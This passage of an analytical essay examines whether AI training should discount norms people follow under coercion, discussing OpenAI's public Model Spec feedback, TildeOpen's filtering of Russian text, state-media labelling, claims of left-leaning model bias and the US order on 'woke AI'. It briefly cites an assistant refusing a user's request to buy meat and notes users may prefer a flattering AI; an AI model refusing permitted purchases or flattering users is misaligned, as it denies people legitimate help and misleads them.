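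OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, in their native language if they preferred. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

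Participants ranked answers without reading the rules, so the result doesn't show that 80 percent of the public supports the Model Spec. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. That training may partly explain why its rankings matched people's.

OpenAI's account doesn't discuss whether participants had reason to fear reprisals. Most of them probably risked little by ranking a chatbot's answers. But someone whose husband reads her phone, or whose relatives would recognise her story, might hesitate to explain why she preferred an answer that criticised wifely obedience. The participants originally came from more than 50 countries, and some may have left places where it was dangerous to speak freely. They could now be more candid than people who stayed, but they may also have disagreed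 more with local norms before they left.

In a follow-up post, OpenAI explains that participants also rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Other participants didn't see these additions. This gives a dissenter some protection from them, but they can't second her criterion, and she can't find out whether they share it. Voting on each other's proposals, as Anthropic's participants did, can reveal such hidden agreement. In a small community, however, a proposal's wording might identify its author. An organiser could reduce this risk by rewriting proposals before sharing them.

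OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. This is a sensible place to start if everyone can speak freely. But in a community like the one in Centola and colleagues' simulation, nearly everyone would publicly support a norm that nearly everyone disliked, so an exercise that looked for agreement would find wide agreement on that norm.

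To detect this, organisers could ask half of a community a question directly and the other half through a list, but they would need far more people. The Russian lists had margins of about 10 percentage points with 1,600 respondents. With 50 respondents from one country, the margin would be more than 50 points, which would make the result useless. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback of this kind, so later exercises may be larger. Larger samples won't help unless the organisers also ask in a way that protects people.

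### Replacing inference with stated standards

A developer could avoid the problem of coerced evidence by deciding in advance how its AI should behave. Rodemann and colleagues call this prescriptive alignment and contrast it with empirical alignment, which fits an AI to observed human behaviour. In both cases, training can be a matter of making the distance

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

as small as possible. Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ω for the target, and the functions f and g convert the two into a form that allows comparison. In empirical alignment, ω comes from what people do, and in prescriptive alignment it comes from axioms.

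Rodemann and colleagues object to training on behaviour mainly for statistical reasons. Some people can't or won't take part in a study, and some participants skip the sensitive questions. Collecting more data from the same kinds of people doesn't shrink these errors, just as more texts from group A wouldn't correct the estimate for group B. People also react to the AI systems that learn from them, so the behaviour a developer measures this year may partly be the result of last year's model. Rodemann and colleagues are most concerned about training on behaviour before release, because the resulting biases are hard to separate from everything else in the model. They prefer that developers observe how people respond to a finished model and make explicit changes to it.

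They also argue that people are better at agreeing on principles than at following them. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she should prefer tea to milk. Most people accept this rule but break it when comparing many options. One remedy is to work out, after each answer, which other preferences follow from it and never ask about those, so that the final ranking can't contradict itself.

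This remedy helps when people's choices are inconsistent, but coerced people can choose consistently. A worker who attends every parade under threat breaks no axiom of rational choice. To discount his attendance, a developer would need a moral or political standard, and people agree about those far less than they agree about consistency.

Rodemann and colleagues support their case with an experiment that compared two methods of choosing each next word in GPT2-XL, an old language model. One method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, by 87 to 83, while the other scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety, by 90 to 82. Human judges preferred the second method for coherence 66 percent of the time. The stated standard of coherence and variety therefore predicted readers' preferences better than resemblance to human writing did. But it counts as the better standard only because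 people preferred the results, and their preferences are observed behaviour too. The experiment is therefore good evidence against imitating human text too closely, but weak evidence that a developer can manage without asking people anything.

Kazeev and Phan's workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes a broader proposal, that every AI system should meet four minimum standards. Competence, which roughly means solving the user's actual problem, is the objective, while accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how the system may pursue it. For example, an assistant may help a salesman write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a testimonial, however many sales it would bring.

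Above this floor, the AI should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give family in career advice. Kazeev and Phan would train for the floor first, then for local variation above it. They would also publish each version of the floor so that people could challenge it.

Their example of bribery comes closest to a coerced norm. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard these attitudes as sensible responses to bad institutions. A father who pays an official to get his son into hospital may have no other way. But an AI that learned from him to treat bribes as normal could help keep those institutions going. The floor rules this out without anyone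 measuring how free he was to refuse.

They also cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30 percent of adults believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. A learner that inferred parents' beliefs from their behavior would considerably overestimate how many think physical punishment is necessary. Coercion need not explain this gap, since parents also hit their children when they lose their temper. Relying on stated standards can therefore correct for weakness of will as well as fear, but it can also overrule people who sincerely and freely disagree with those standards.

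Kazeev and Phan answer several objections:

- **Users may prefer an AI that flatters them.** They reply that developers already treat flattery as a defect, and that what is commercially possible can change. This doesn't show that a company could adopt the floor alone and keep its customers.
- **Adding up preferences is more democratic.** They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that training on ratings gives power to whichever people a company happened to pay. The second point is a good one against current practice, but a fair vote with secret ballots would escape it.
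- **The floor is itself a product of Western culture.** They accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition. But they argue that each standard has an external check, since facts can show that a claim is false whatever the population thinks of it.
- **An AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.** This is roughly coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They reply that nobody knows how to work out what people would want, whereas developers can test for accuracy now. They also don't want an AI to start telling kind lies because it has concluded that an idealised humanity would approve.

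The external checks also limit what the floor can do about coercion. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether a wife should obey her husband. The assistant could be accurate about the law and honest about its uncertainty whichever side it took. Kazeev and Phan themselves say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and can only come from aggregating people's views. On this question the assistant would again have to infer values from what people say, including what they say under pressure.

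Lawfulness raises a different problem. Kazeev and Phan define it as rules that apply predictably and to everyone, including the state, and they stress that this doesn't make every statute just. But a state could enforce a guardianship law predictably. They say their commitments would stop an AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation, but it isn't clear how the four standards would do so where the law permits the practice. A developer could add a standard about coercion or equality, but would then have to justify it without an external check. Who should write such standards is a separate dispute.

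### When each correction could act

Removing sources works best before pretraining, when developers already filter their text. They could also reweight the text by repeating some sources or sampling others less, but they seldom know enough about its authors to make it representative of a population.

A developer can reweight raters, protect them or model the pressure on them when it collects and uses their judgements in post-training. Developers normally train a reward model as if each rater chose the answer she liked better. They could add a term for the penalty she expects if she ignores the guidelines, but researchers don't yet seem to have fitted such a term to real ratings. The closest tests are simulations, such as those in which Freedman and colleagues gave a robot a wrong list of the options a person could choose from.

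Developers have used stated standards much more. Rodemann and colleagues mention Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used rule-based rewards to train its reasoning. Developers can also apply rules after training, either while the model generates text or when a separate system checks its answers. Public input can affect any of these rules, as it did when OpenAI changed the Model Spec.

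Corrections made after pretraining are easier to revise, but they have to overcome what the model has already learned, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models. For example, a written rule against telling wives to obey might change an assistant's advice to a woman who hates washing the dishes, but the assistant might still infer what she wants from the pretraining text.

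## Whether the correction imports its designers' politics

An AI can't discount coerced norms until someone tells it which norms those are. One developer might classify wives' obedience to their husbands as coerced but not the rule against mocking a colleague's religion, while another might do the opposite. A critic could fairly suspect both developers of using the discount to ignore norms they dislike.

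### From a label to a conclusion

The objection has four steps:

1. Someone must classify norms as coerced or free.
2. People disagree about how to classify them, often along political lines.
3. When a learner discounts the evidence for a norm, it falls back on its prior.
4. The designers choose the prior.

The designers therefore end up with roughly the opinions they started with, which now look like the findings of a machine.

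Suppose, with invented numbers, that two learners watch the same worker attend ten parades. One starts out 80 percent sure that he likes parades, and the other 20 percent sure. As before, each attendance has a likelihood ratio of 2.72 if he was free to stay home and about 1.04 if he would have lost his job for staying home. If the ten attendances are independent, their combined ratio is about 22,000 if he was free to stay home and 1.5 if his job was at risk.

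| Starting probability that he likes parades | After ten free acts | After ten coerced acts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Above 99.9% | 86% |
| 20% | Above 99.9% | 28% |

After seeing ten free acts, the learners reach the same conclusion. After ten coerced acts, they are still 58 points apart, down from 60 at the start. The doubtful learner would need to see about 200 coerced acts to reach 99.9 percent confidence.

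Both learners are reasoning correctly, since weak evidence shouldn't settle a disagreement. The problem is that the designer chooses whether to label the acts free or coerced, and he can work out the effect of each label beforehand. If he starts at 20 percent, labeling the ten acts free will lead his learner to conclude that the worker likes parades, while labeling them coerced will keep the learner close to his own opinion.

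Designers only partly choose a language model's prior. It comes largely from text they didn't write, and Christian and colleagues found that some of that prior survives a great deal of later training. But designers do choose which text to include. If they delete what one group of people wrote on a subject, the model will rely on what everyone else wrote about it.

### What TildeOpen left out

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real correction of this kind. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages. The developers first removed blacklisted websites in every language. These included Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The developers consider themselves legally obliged to remove the sanctioned sites.

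They still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 clusters with a statistical method that groups documents by words that tend to occur together. They then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which contained about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

Their justification is close to the argument for discounting coerced norms. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. Later restrictions effectively criminalise public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to be one-sided because of "legal suppression of the alternatives" rather than agreement among Russians.

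This is a good argument. The penalty is severe and anyone can look it up. It threatens people who post on forums as well as journalists at state television, so a blacklist of websites couldn't correct for it. Under the compliance formula, a threat of 15 years in prison would make praise for the war almost no evidence of what the writer thinks. A criterion based on written law is also easier for outsiders to check than a designer's feeling that a norm is oppressive.

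However, the filter removes more text than the argument justifies. Web collections contain Russian text from long before 2022, and Russian speakers write from countries where the law can't reach them. A topic filter would remove a 2015 essay on medieval history or an exile's article against the war along with the propaganda. It would also remove the strongest evidence, which is criticism by people inside Russia who risked prison to publish it.

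Bergmanis and colleagues also object to what the text says, such as hate speech against LGBT people and attempts to justify the invasion. They mention that EU law protects people from discrimination over their sexual orientation. These may be good reasons to remove a text, but they would apply equally to hateful text that someone wrote freely. If a user asks TildeOpen in Russian about gay couples, the model has to rely on the remaining Russian text and on the other 33 languages, so European opinion will probably have more influence on its answer.

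The developers applied no such topic filter to any other language because, they say, text in the other languages comes from places where people can and do express a variety of views. But those languages include Turkish, Hungarian and Serbian. In the October 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, controlled outlets produced 91 percent of the state media pages in Turkish, 99.8 percent in Hungarian, and 95 to 100 percent in Serbian, depending on the script, compared with 94 percent in Russian. State media also made up a larger share of all pages in these three languages (3 to 7 percent) than in Russian (1 percent).

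These figures show that the developers needed to compare languages, which their paper doesn't do. They could have set a threshold, such as whether a country imprisons people for taking one side of a topic, and checked all 34 languages against it. Russian might still have been the only language to fail. The figures don't show that Turkish, Hungarian or Serbian speakers lack open debate, because the audit covered state media and not the private newspapers, blogs and forums where much of that debate takes place.

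Tilde is based in Latvia, which borders Russia, and EU and Latvian public funds supported the work. Rejecting the filter on those grounds would be a genetic fallacy, but they are a reason to want the comparison.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may reduce what the model learns about Russian society, for example from forum discussions. They haven't tested the model for political bias, because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda. Training was too expensive for them to repeat with individual design choices removed, so it isn't known whether removing that 5 percent changed what the model says about Ukraine or gay rights.

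### A broadcaster that changed category

Specialists who classify media full-time also have to make judgements that others could dispute. The audit took its labels from the State Media Monitor database and merged three of its categories into "controlled". According to State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025), one of these categories consists of private outlets that depend on government contracts or advertising. The audit therefore gives a private newspaper that needs government advertising the same label as Russia's RT.

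State Media Monitor labelled the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, independent from 2022 to 2024. It changed the label to "state-controlled" in 2025, after President Trump's administration took direct control of the agency. *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) explains that the agency keeps this label because of reported interference in Voice of America's journalism, not just because of funding cuts. In January 2026, for example, the US radio network NPR reported that an executive had urged editors at the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump.

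The change seems reasonable, but people could dispute either label. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes that critics had often questioned the agency's independence, partly because the government required its outlets to share certain editorials. It also says that editorial safeguards still distinguished the outlets from state-controlled media. A supporter of the administration, however, might argue that an elected president has every right to direct a government broadcaster.

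The label's scope is also debatable. The agency funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, but these are separate non-profits. State Media Monitor says they need individual assessments, whereas the audit lists them under the agency's label. The database also dropped the American public broadcaster PBS in 2025 and later restored it after a reassessment, according to State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)*.

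These decisions can have large effects. Li and colleagues found 15.7 million English pages from American state media and counted 58.3 percent of them, about 9 million, as controlled. None would have counted as controlled under the 2024 labels, so one decision about one agency reclassified them all. Because the audit applies the 2025 labels to every year, these pages include articles that Voice of America published a decade before the takeover.

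### Whether harmless models must lean left

Designers can also introduce their politics through the general goals of training, without classifying any norm as coerced. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which is also a priority of the political left. Honesty means following the best evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that evidence.

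Hagendorff adds that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, but that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no instructions to honour authority or tradition. He therefore expects training a model to behave well to make it lean left, and he thinks researchers who call this lean a bias are undermining that training.

If he is right about the goals, designers who share them may also notice coercion selectively. They might quickly spot the threat behind a rule that children must obey their father but overlook the one behind a rule that employees must use inclusive language.

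There is some evidence that models lean left. Hagendorff cites many studies that found this, including research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left. But he concedes that much of this research has poor methods, especially studies that give models questionnaires designed for people. He also concedes that models lean left on some topics and right on others, and that rewording a question can change the result. He still finds the number of studies pointing the same way convincing. However, if many of them share a faulty method, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

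Other results don't fit a simple lean to the left. In Elle's tests, the reward models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. These groups aren't uniformly conservative, but few people would have predicted this result from Hagendorff's argument.

Even if most models lean left, the lean wouldn't be inevitable. People on both sides of politics want to prevent harm but disagree about who is being harmed. For example, opponents of abortion think it kills a child, so a model they trained could be just as concerned with harm and give conservative answers. The lean would then come from the trainers' idea of harm rather than from harmlessness itself.

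Some developers have said they want to remove the lean. In 2025, Meta wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, and that it wanted its Llama models to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Hagendorff mentions that xAI has presented its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. These statements of intent aren't evidence of success, but they show that developers disagree about whether the lean is a fault.

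A policy of explaining both sides is sensible for many questions, but a model can learn only the sides that people have put into words. If everyone who dislikes a norm is afraid to say so, there will seem to be only one side. A model that follows Meta's policy might then describe the norm as uncontroversial, even though the model's designers wanted neutrality.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

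The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order from July 2025, requires language models sold to the US federal government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

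*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the budget director, Russell Vought, tells agencies how to apply the order. It repeats the two principles but doesn't mention DEI. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the memo reads more like ordinary guidance on high-risk contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

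Under the memo, agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They may also ask for bias test results, such as comparisons of a model's answers to paired political questions. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for other agencies, published a separate draft contract clause that would have given the government more power to check AI systems. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft again called DEI a dogma and would have let the government assess AI systems and suspend their use. GSA postponed the clause that month, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*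 (2026). It then published a revised proposal, with comments open until 3 August 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* says the revised clause still requires developers to follow "unbiased AI principles".

The privacy organisation EPIC and its partners object that nobody has defined "ideological neutrality". An administration could therefore judge models by its own benchmarks and press developers to make them suit its politics. Naming DEI as a dogma doesn't solve this, because it settles one disputed case without giving a rule for the others.

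The order's rule against deliberate judgements also creates a difficulty for anyone who corrects for coercion. Suppose a model learns from censored newspapers that nearly everyone supports a certain government. Because its developer didn't intend this, the model may satisfy the neutrality principle, although it might still violate the requirement to be truthful. A developer who discounted the newspapers would have made a deliberate judgement, which an official could call ideological. The developer's best defence would probably be to publish the discounting rule where users could readily find it.

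### Leaving the data alone

Defenders of the discount can reply that leaving the data uncorrected is also a choice. A learner that leaves out the threat behind the parade effectively sets the sanction at zero, which is as definite an assumption as setting it at 4, and in this case is false. Similarly, if Tilde had kept all its Russian text, Russia's censorship laws would have influenced a Latvian model more.

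This reply correctly shows that both options involve a choice, but it doesn't show that the designer's choice is better. A critic could also prefer the uncorrected data because many governments, churches and employers have distorted it in different directions, whereas a company would apply the same correction to every user. The reply is more convincing when a single power has done most of the distorting, as with Russian text about the war.

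### Blind criteria and rival coders

A developer could limit its own influence by fixing the criteria for coercion before seeing which norms they affect. The criteria might cover how large the penalty is, who imposes it and whether people can leave. Coders could then apply them to descriptions that don't identify the norm. For example, a coder might read that anyone who publicly rejects a certain position can go to prison for 15 years. If she doesn't know whether the position concerns a war or the climate, she can't favour her own side. Waight and colleagues similarly didn't tell raters which language an answer had come from.

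Some norms would still be easy to recognise, and someone has to choose the criteria for coercion. A libertarian might want to count the threat of prison for tax evasion as coercion but not the threat of losing a job, whereas a socialist might want the opposite. It would help if people with opposing politics had to agree on the criteria before any of them saw the results.

A developer could also hire coders with opposing politics and run the learner separately with each coder's labels. Li and colleagues did something similar when they repeated part of their audit with labels from 2022, which predate the relabelling of the US Agency for Global Media. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose under both sets of labels, from 33 percent in 2013 to 82 percent in 2025 with the 2022 labels and from 39 to 93 percent with the 2025 labels.

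When coders disagree, treating them as equally likely to be right can still favour one side. Suppose one coder says that the worker was free to skip all ten parades, and the other says that he would have lost his job. A learner that gives each coder an equal chance of being right ends up almost exactly where it would if the second coder were right, not about halfway between their conclusions. If it starts at 80 percent, it ends at 86 percent, and if it starts at 20 percent, it ends at 28 percent.

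This happens because perfect attendance is evidence of a threat. In the compliance formula, a worker who likes parades attends 73 percent of them when he is free, so he would attend ten in a row only about 4 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent under the threat. The learner's estimate therefore mostly agrees with the coder who said he was coerced. That may be correct, but the learner would make the same inference about a genuine enthusiast who never misses a parade.

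The developer should therefore publish both results instead of averaging them, and could also publish the results under different priors. If the results are far apart, the evidence hasn't settled the question. An assistant could then tell a user that people disagree about how to interpret the norm, and ask her what she wants.

### Letting the public decide

If designers' politics are the problem, the public could decide instead, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for this. The paper distinguishes deciding which norms an AI should follow from training it to follow them. RLHF is only a training method, which a company could use with ratings from experts or from the public, so it isn't democratic merely because many people supply the ratings.

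Steingrüber and Baum start from moral uncertainty. If we knew which norms were correct, we could justify building them into an AI on that basis. Since we don't, a company that builds in norms its users reject may be coercing them without justification. They give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. Giving everyone the AI affects a say in its norms might provide the missing justification. Designers who want to discount coerced norms have a particular reason to take this argument seriously, because they might otherwise impose norms themselves.

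But they also think that a refusal isn't coercion if the user can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat herself, since she is still free to have it. Keeping several AIs available that discount coerced norms to different degrees might therefore prevent coercion without any vote. This would help people who choose their own software, but not a woman whose husband chooses the assistant for the household.

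Steingrüber and Baum also discuss whether a vote would produce better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more likely to be right as more people vote, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Both conditions may fail for coerced norms, because people copy their neighbours' opinions and may have learned the norm under threat.

A democratic process also needs rules, and those rules need a justification. Some people may reject the assumption that everyone's vote should count equally. And if the process includes only norms that everyone accepts, there may be too few to guide an AI.

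Coercion makes the rules harder to justify. If a public discussion has to be free of coercion, the organisers must know who is under pressure before they ask which norms are coerced. A secret ballot would protect frightened voters, but if a norm binds a tenth of a town and benefits everyone else, the majority may well still vote to call it voluntary.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input but leave open how to divide the work. For coerced norms, the public might decide how severe a penalty has to be before it counts as coercion, and researchers might then measure the penalties. This would leave the moral judgement to the public and give researchers less room to favour their own politics.

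### Norms the designers favour

Designers can test their own consistency by applying the definition of a coercion-sustained norm to a norm they like. Suppose a new law forbids restaurants to turn away Black customers in a town where most white owners have always done so. If the fines ended, many owners would go back to their old practice. In a secret ballot, some of them might vote to end the fines. Others might vote to keep them, because they would gladly serve everyone but fear losing white customers to restaurants that turn Black customers away. If the first group is larger, the law is coercion-sustained among the owners.

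The definition gives a vote only to people who would face the sanction, so the Black customers get no vote here, just as slaveholders get no vote on slavery. A designer who dislikes this result and wants to let the customers vote would also have to let the beneficiaries of other norms vote, including norms he dislikes.

If an owner serves Black customers only to avoid a fine, the learner is right to discount his behaviour as evidence of his values. This doesn't count against the law, because the case for it rests on what happens to the people it protects, not on the owners' support. Black Americans who sat at segregated lunch counters risked arrest and violence, so their protests were strong evidence that they valued equal treatment. The norm's classification as coercion-sustained can also change, since owners a generation later might serve everyone even without the law and vote to keep it.

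The same test applies to public statements. Suppose a company praises diversity in 2021 to avoid bad publicity, then drops the subject in 2025 to keep a federal contract. Both decisions are weak evidence of what its managers value, and a designer who discounts only one of them is letting his politics decide which evidence to discount.
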